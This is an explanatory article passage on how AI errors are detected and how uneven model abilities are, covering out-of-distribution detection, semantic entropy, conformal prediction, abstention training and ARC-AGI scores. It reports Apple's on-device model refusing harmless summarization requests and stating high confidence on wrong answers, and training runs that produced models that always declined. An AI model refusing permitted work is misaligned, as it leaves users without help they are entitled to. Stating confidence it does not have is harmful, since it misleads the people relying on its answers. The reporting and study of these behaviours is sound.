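The obvious remedies only partly work. Developers can add a class for "other", but this works best when the unfamiliar inputs a system later meets resemble the examples in that class. One network learned to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It then identified bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Developers can also train a network to be unsure about a wide range of extra pictures. This improved detection of unfamiliar pictures on most tests, but lowered accuracy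 by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar pictures, which users would want the network to recognize.

Knowing that an input is unfamiliar also isn't enough to decide what to do next. A blurred picture may need cleaning up, while a new kind of object may call for retraining. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) proved that a single score can't always distinguish kinds of unfamiliar input, because very different inputs can have the same score. Their detector takes several measurements, but to get them it has to run an image-generating model on every picture.

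### Is a universal detector possible?

A detector usually has to learn from familiar data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when this can work. They counted it as working only if the detector's error rate approaches the lowest possible one as the amount of familiar data grows, for every allowed kind of unfamiliar data.

"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" (Fang et al., 2022) proves that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in general if they may overlap with familiar ones. Detection can be impossible even without overlap, because the same training examples fit many different boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar. The paper also identifies cases where detection is learnable, such as pictures that clearly differ from the training data in both subject and style. It concludes that developers shouldn't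 expect one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, turned several negative results into positive ones by relaxing the standard for learnability. The strict standard requires a fixed number of training examples that is enough in every allowed case, while theirs lets the number depend on the case. Under the relaxed standard, a system can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if a known minimum gap separates them from familiar ones, but a lack of overlap alone still isn't enough.

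If every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one, the detector can accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as it gets more training examples.

But this can take a very large number of examples. Suppose familiar inputs vary from 0 to 1 on each of several measurements, and each example covers a block 0.1 wide. Covering the whole range takes 1,000 examples with three measurements and ten billion with ten. Real photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images, which may be one reason detectors do better in practice than the theory suggests.

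The two sets of results are compatible. Detection is possible under the right assumptions about unfamiliar data, but familiar data can't confirm those assumptions. In the experiment with dogs, the features the detector used contained no such gap.

### Comparing several answers

Disagreement between networks can reveal errors without measuring how familiar an input is. If several networks give conflicting answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Averaging separately trained networks performed best in Ovadia and colleagues' tests on distorted pictures, but ten networks take about ten times as much computation to train and run as one. Li, Lu and colleagues report that more training data tends to make such networks agree more, even on inputs unlike any in that data.

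With a language model, it is easier to ask the same model several times, but different wordings can make its answers look more varied than they are. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, address this by comparing meanings. A simple version works like this:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Use a language model to group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer to a question about France's capital.
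3. Find the share p of answers in each group, and add up −p ln p over all the groups. The total is the semantic entropy.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is 0. A split of five, three and two gives 1.03, and ten answers with different meanings give 2.30.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79. A similar measure that ignored meaning reached 0.69, as did a classifier trained on the models' internal activity. The classifier did worse when the questions differed from those in its training data. Semantic entropy needs no graded examples, but it requires ten answers and many comparisons for every question. The models tested date from 2023.

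Agreement among samples can't reveal an error that a model makes consistently. Suppose a model gives the right answer to one question 99% of the time, and the same wrong answer to another question just as often. For either question, ten samples will all agree about 90% of the time, giving a semantic entropy of zero, so the samples don't show which answer is right. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, and they state that it doesn't help with systematic ones, such as common misconceptions learned from training data.

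Asking a second model may not help either. In Wunderlich's car wash test, 42 of the 53 models were wrong on a single try, so a second model picked at random would have repeated the first one's mistake 79% of the time.

### The audit of Apple's on-device model

Apple lets developers use its small language model, which has about 3 billion parameters, in their apps. The model runs on the user's device, typically without a second system checking its answers. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested whether a user or developer could tell when the model was wrong.

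On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100, although most of its answers were wrong. The AUROC was 0.47, so its confidence didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Three other small models scored between 0.47 and 0.52, so the fault isn't unique to Apple's model. The researchers also tried to predict errors in about 3,000 high-confidence answers from 15 features that a user can see, such as length, reading difficulty and hedging words, but the AUROC was only 0.55.

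Agreement across five samples did much better, with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on school mathematics. The length of a single answer helped somewhat in mathematics (0.68) but hardly at all on trivia (0.51).

The researchers then added a program that withheld answers when the five samples disagreed too much. On 103 factual questions, accuracy among the answers given rose from 43% to 83%, but the system answered only 28% of the questions.

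| | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44 | 59 | 0 |
| With the agreement check | 24 | 5 | 74 |

The check removed 54 wrong answers, but also 20 of the 44 right ones. It took five times as much computation, which on a phone uses more battery and can slow the reply.

The check also helped with questions built on a false premise, such as questions about things that don't exist. On 76 of these, it reduced the share of confidently invented answers from 75% to 3%. Some of this drop probably occurred because the check withholds answers often, including 72% of those to ordinary factual questions.

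Apple's model can also be too cautious. It refused to summarize 57 of 310 harmless texts, while the other three models refused none, and Apple's more permissive setting made almost no difference. Adjusting a single caution threshold couldn't fix both the refusals and the inventions, because reducing one would increase the other.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. For multiple-choice questions and a 90% target, it can work like this:

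1. Collect 99 questions with known answers, and record the probability that the model gives to the right option in each.
2. Sort these probabilities from highest to lowest, and use the 90th as the cutoff. Suppose it is 15%.
3. For a new question, output every option with a probability of at least 15%. If the four options have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the set contains the first two.

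The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new question could equally well have appeared anywhere among the other 99. The probability the model assigns to its right option is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being in the top 90. This holds even for a poor model, though its sets of options will be larger.

A system could answer when its set of possible answers contains one option and ask for help when it contains more. But the 90% rate at which these sets contain the right answer is an average over all questions. The rate could be 95% for common questions and only 45% for a rare kind that makes up a tenth of the total.

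As Terven and colleagues point out, the guarantee also doesn't cover the error rate among the answers a system chooses to give. Suppose a system answers only when its set contains one option, which happens in 400 of 1,000 cases. If 100 of the 1,000 sets leave out the correct answer, and 80 of those are among the 400, then 20% of the system's answers are wrong, even though the sets as a whole meet the 90% target.

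A small change in how a model runs can break exchangeability. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They kept the trained models and the kind of question the same and varied only numerical precision and temperature, a setting that makes probabilities more or less extreme.

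Researchers ran the models in a compressed form at a low temperature. When they calibrated the cutoff under the same settings, the answer sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. With cutoffs calibrated under other settings, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst result was 50.8%. In some other tests, mismatched settings did little harm or made the sets larger than necessary.

In the four-option example, halving the temperature squares each probability and then rescales them to add up to 100%. The probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% become about 83%, 14%, 2% and 1%. The second option now falls just below the 15% cutoff, so the set will miss the right answer if that option is correct.

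A developer can calibrate under every setting they might use and keep the most inclusive cutoff. This restores the guarantee for those settings but produces larger sets of answers. To handle questions on a new subject, *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the one being asked. Its sets contained the right answer more often than standard ones did. Like ordinary recalibration, both methods need calibration data relevant to the new conditions.

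### Training a model to express doubt

Ordinary training often encourages guessing because it rewards only correct answers, but developers can change the reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to state its confidence, q, with each answer. A right answer earned 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earned −q².

If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 if the model states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. When the stated confidence is accurate, the expected reward is p², so the model also gets a higher reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the reward were for calibration alone, a model could get the maximum by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence.

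On questions like those it was trained on, the model's expected calibration error was 3 percentage points, compared with 37 for a model trained only to be correct. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 62% and 63%. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the model's calibration error was 21 points, which is large but much lower than the other model's 46. Its AUROC on those sets was 0.68, compared with 0.50 for the other model.

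### Training a model to decline

A system that edits files or databases also has to act on its doubt. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose between attempting a task and taking a safe fallback, such as answering "I don't know". The obvious reward is 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate value, c, for the fallback.

With this reward, standard training sometimes produced a model that always took the fallback. Once a model almost never attempts the task, training has almost no successes to reinforce. Arora and colleagues instead trained the model to maximize

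(1 − c) ln(chance of success) + c ln(chance of avoiding an error)

The logarithm gives small chances of success more weight. Raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% adds as much to the first term as raising it from 40% to 80%, so training keeps pushing the model to attempt the task.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to follow instructions about how cautious to be, then tested it on problems from AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition. It gave wrong answers to 79.1% of the problems when told to always attempt an answer, and to 8.9% when told to avoid guessing. The share it solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points, to at most about 18%, so at least a third of the answers it gave when told to avoid guessing were still wrong.

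Although the model had trained only on mathematics, its caution carried over somewhat to other subjects. Instructions to be careful also made it better at declining unanswerable questions on AbstentionBench, a test by Kirichenko and colleagues. In Minesweeper, rewarding a fallback raised another model's success rate from 67% to 77% and cut its errors from 17% to 6%. So caution doesn't always reduce success, perhaps because safer early moves leave better positions.

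Models can also learn to follow an explicit confidence target, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026). The study attributes earlier failures to training methods that lost the information about the target and to unstable reward sizes.

It may be easier to train a separate judge than to retrain the model that answers. Terven and colleagues left one copy of Qwen3-14B unchanged to answer questions and trained another on 8,000 graded answers to estimate how likely an answer was to be right. The system answered only if this estimate was above a threshold.

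On new trivia questions, using the trained judge instead of the original model's recalibrated estimates of its own correctness raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. For every 1,000 questions, that is about 264 right answers instead of 156, with about 45 wrong ones in both cases. Reinforcement learning on the answering model brought no consistent improvement, though those training runs were short.

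The judge did less well on a second set of questions, which came from Google searches. The scoring penalized wrong answers as Kalai and colleagues propose, at thresholds of 65% and 85%. The judge beat the original estimates but still averaged below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher. Automatic grading may have made the result look worse, because it marked answers wrong if they didn't match a listed wording.

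### Which errors each method can catch

| Method | Can catch | Tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | A photograph of a cat sent to a chest X-ray network | The car wash question, because all its words are common | False alarms on unusual inputs that the system handles well |
| Comparing answers | An invented birthday that changes from one try to the next | A misconception that the model repeats every time | Several times the computation, and some right answers withheld |
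| Conformal prediction | A question on which several options are plausible | Errors caused by changes since calibration | Sets that may be too large to be useful |
| Training confidence or abstention | Mistakes like those in the training examples, including repeated ones | Mistakes on unfamiliar kinds of question | Graded examples, and a risk of declining too often |

Developers can combine these methods, but each added check can also withhold more right answers. The number withheld depends partly on how accurate the system is without the checks. The check on Apple's model removed 54 wrong answers and withheld 20 right ones. That good ratio was possible because the model was wrong more often than right.

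A more accurate system hands over more right answers for each error it catches, if its warnings are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The system in the opening example, which was right 90% of the time, handed over 130 right answers to catch 70 errors, or about two for each error. A system that is right 98% of the time, with equally good warnings, will hand over about 142 right answers to catch 14 errors, or about ten for each error. Checking those cases is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about 11 times as much as a check.

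## Is the gap closing as models improve?

AI models used to do far worse than people on the puzzles researchers have tracked longest, and now do about as well or better. It is less clear whether their abilities are becoming more even overall, because researchers have only begun to measure that. Models' ability to recognize their own mistakes has improved less consistently than their accuracy.

### An index of unevenness

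Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a number for how uneven a model's abilities are compared with people's. The researchers work at Google DeepMind. Their jaggedness index takes three steps:

1. For each task, subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores, which measures how much people differ. The result, z, is how many standard deviations the model is above or below the average person.
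2. Limit z to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one extreme result can't dominate.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of the z values across all N tasks:

J = √[((z₁ − z̄)² + … + (z_N − z̄)²) / N]

Here z̄ is the average of the z values. A model that is equally far above or below people on every task has an index of 0, so a low index doesn't mean a model is good.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Gemini models and two tests, the AIME mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1.

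| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME score, out of 15 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
| Average z | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z values. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because the newer model improved much more on the puzzles than on the mathematics, where there was little room to improve. Two benchmarks can't show that Gemini's abilities became more even overall, and Morris and colleagues present the figures only as an illustration.

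The index also depends heavily on which people the models are compared with. The AIME average comes from students who are strong at mathematics. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 on that test, and their indexes would be about 2.0 and 1.3. The direction of change would be the same, but both models would look much more uneven. Even a model with perfect scores on both tests would have an index of 0.47, because a perfect AIME score is further above the human average than a perfect puzzle score is.

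A bigger problem for measuring failures on easy tasks is that z can't go below −3. Suppose people average 98% on a task, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A model that gets 92% right has a z of −3, and so does one that gets 40% right. A model could therefore improve from 40% to 92% on the task without changing its index.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to be hard for AI but solvable by people without special knowledge. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps this format but combines several rules in a puzzle.

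ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones. Scoring depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so trying everything at random gets a low score.

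| Version | Human results | Early AI result | Best AI result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64% on average in one study; 97% and 98% for two testers | About 20% (2020 contest winner) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two people solved every puzzle | 24% (2025 contest winner) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | People completed every game | Below 1% (March 2026) | 81.2% in the standard setup, 100% in another |

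The human results for the first two versions come partly from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and the latest AI scores come mostly from ARC Prize's *Results*. Each game was completed by some people, but not necessarily by everyone who played it. The foundation's baseline for each level includes only results from players who finished that level.

Models took about five years to do well on the first version. On the second, they reached 89% within 15 months. On the third, they went from below 1% to most of the available points in about six months. In the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026 and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

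The jump in scores on ARC-AGI-1 came from a new method, training models to reason, rather than from larger models. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, language models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on the test as of March 2026, while models trained to reason did well.

### How much the setup matters

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on what a model can remember between moves. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write and loses the rest of its reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that this lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarized old material instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

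OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with similar settings, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

This makes some popular comparisons misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different setups. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still a very large gain in two months. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives later scores in the standard setup of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% with the adapter.

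The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defends the standard setup as the only equal comparison between companies. For comparing models with people, the adapter seems fairer, since the human players also kept their thoughts between moves. With it, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games.

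### Are new tests chosen to make models fail?

ARC Prize says it designs its tests to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people, so it needs a new version whenever models catch up. Low scores on each new version therefore partly reflect how the designers chose the tasks. These scores show that a weakness exists, but not how common it is or how long it will last.

Designers can't select for weaknesses that don't exist, though, so the gap may be closing if tasks that people find easy and models fail are getting harder to find. There are some signs that they are. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the first version, so designers had to use puzzles that were harder for people too. Humanity's First Exam also had to select for questions that models sometimes got wrong, and the top five models still scored above the human average. Faisal says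 ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether models can invent new ideas, a task few people would consider easy.

The ARC-AGI tests leave out perception, one of the main remaining weaknesses, because their designers wanted to test reasoning. Success on them is therefore little evidence that a model can count mugs or read clocks correctly. They don't cover physical work either, and ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

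Once a test is public, the bias can go the other way, because developers can train models for it. A model can generate puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation suspects that this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. During testing, Gemini 3's reasoning matched the numbers in the grid to the colors that ARC-AGI uses, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colors.

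A similar dispute arose over Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's result on ARC-AGI-3 with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness and did no better than Claude Fable 5, which it had clearly beaten on ARC-AGI-3. It described the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

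Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a poor result on one game could be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, though far less than on ARC-AGI-3. Most likely, the improvement is real and extends beyond ARC-AGI-3, but is smaller than the public score implies.

Better engineering around a model can also close much of the gap. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a freely available model that ran offline on a single graphics card for ARC-AGI-3. The system saved confirmed rules, reusable programs and rejected guesses in files, and it did not train on the test games. It scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 and, using four cards, 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2. Frieder attributes these results to many separate improvements rather than to any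 single one.

### Sudden surges or a rising tide

ARC-AGI-3 looks like a case of AI suddenly acquiring an ability. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes a study of whether such jumps are typical. The researchers contrast "crashing waves", in which models go from almost always failing at a kind of task to almost always succeeding within a few years, with a "rising tide", in which they improve gradually on many tasks at once. Earlier work by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had found evidence of waves. The MIT team looked at thousands of real-world tasks and found that abilities were improving quickly but more smoothly, so waves seemed to be the exception.

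Both findings can be right. ARC-AGI-3 is one narrow format with a public score, which gives companies a reason to concentrate on it, and one missing feature, such as memory between moves, can lower scores on every game. Ordinary work is more varied. A smooth overall rise could also hide sudden changes in particular tasks. If 100 tasks each went from impossible to reliable in a different month, the average would rise by one percentage point a month, but a worker who did only one of those tasks would see an abrupt change.

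### Will the unevenness last?

Morris and colleagues expect unevenness to persist. They call it a structural property of current models and training methods, citing research on blind spots in neural networks and on abilities that are hard to predict from smaller models. They also suggest that training on problems with checkable answers may increase unevenness by improving some skills much more than others. Unevenness falls in their example, but the example is too small to be evidence against their view.

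Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, gives a different reason in The Yale Review. Language models learn by predicting text, while people seek information, act on the world and care about the results, so she argues that the two will have different strengths and weaknesses. ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against the strongest version of this argument, because it requires active exploration and the best models now explore more efficiently than most people. But these models no longer learn only by predicting text. Developers also train them by having them act and rewarding success, so Mitchell's argument may still hold for skills that this extra training doesn't cover.

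*ARC-AGI-3* makes a related prediction. It argues that reasoning models do well where their training covers the subject and a computer can check the answers. On this view, the unevenness depends on where companies invest. They will close the gaps that are valuable to close and where answers are easy to check, and leave others open.

Ethan Mollick, a management professor who helped run the experiment with consultants, expects the unevenness to shift. In *The Shape of AI*, published on One Useful Thing, he argues that one weakness can keep an AI system from doing a whole job, and that fixing it can produce a sudden advance. GPT-4.1 helped researchers redo 12 medical reviews in two days, work that would normally take about 12 years of labor. But it couldn't email other researchers to ask for unpublished data from their studies. This caused less than 1% of the errors, but a person still had to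 be involved. In late 2025, Mollick also named memory as a major weakness, and the effect of the adapter on ARC-AGI-3 fits that account well.

Others think general progress will make the unevenness unimportant. According to Mollick, the writer Tomas Pueyo argues that human ability is mostly fixed while AI ability keeps growing. Running a vending machine could then remain one of an AI system's weaker skills, and the system could still do it better than any person. This would not lower the jaggedness index much, since the system could be slightly better than people at one task and vastly better at another. Morris and colleagues mention the stronger possibility that a sufficiently advanced system could improve its own weak skills until none remained.

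Mollick's account best fits the record so far. Letter counting, grid puzzles and arithmetic problems with irrelevant clauses were standard examples of failure and are now mostly solved, but AI systems still have trouble with visual questions and physical work. Pueyo's view may turn out to be right for many tasks, but being better than people on average wouldn't be enough to close the gap, since KataGo became better than people at Go years ago and could still lose to an amateur.

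### Accuracy and self-knowledge

A model can become more accurate without becoming better at recognizing its mistakes. Lexin Zhou and colleagues raised this concern in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in Nature in 2024. They tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, the newest being GPT-4, on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions.

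Larger models with more post-training were more accurate overall, and models generally did better on questions that people found easier. But users couldn't count on even the best models to avoid mistakes at any level of difficulty. These models also avoided fewer questions than earlier models and gave more plausible but wrong answers. The earlier models weren't necessarily more aware of their limits, because the study also counted replies that failed to address the question as avoidance.

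These findings are now mainly of historical interest. Accuracy on easy questions has continued to rise, although Humanity's First Exam shows that the best models still make occasional mistakes on them. The trend towards models declining to answer less often has partly reversed. For example, GPT-5-mini declined to answer far more of the SimpleQA questions than the earlier o4-mini did.

A model can score better on tests that penalize wrong answers by knowing more, without getting better at recognizing what it doesn't know. The top score on AA-Omniscience rose from 4.8 to 67 in about a year, but a model with the leader's 79% accuracy would score 58 even if it gave wrong answers to all the remaining questions.

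More capable models aren't reliably better at assessing their own abilities. Among the models that Barkan and colleagues tested, only Anthropic's became less overconfident as they became more capable. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training made models worse at declining unanswerable questions. These older results suggest that self-assessment depends on how developers train for it.

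Failing to recognize a mistake was a cause of low scores on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 attempts by two models that scored below 0.5%. Some attempts failed because a model settled on a wrong idea about the game and couldn't abandon it. Later models must have become better at dropping wrong ideas or avoiding them, but in a game the next move quickly exposes a bad guess, which is feedback a model doesn't get when it answers a question about a stranger's birthday.

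Higher accuracy can reduce the harm from unnoticed errors even if models get worse at recognizing their mistakes. Suppose an old model gets 300 of 1,000 answers wrong and flags half of those errors, which leaves 150 without a warning. A new model gets 40 wrong and flags only a quarter, which leaves 30. However, the new model is less likely to flag any given error, and its users have less reason to check because 96% of its answers are right.
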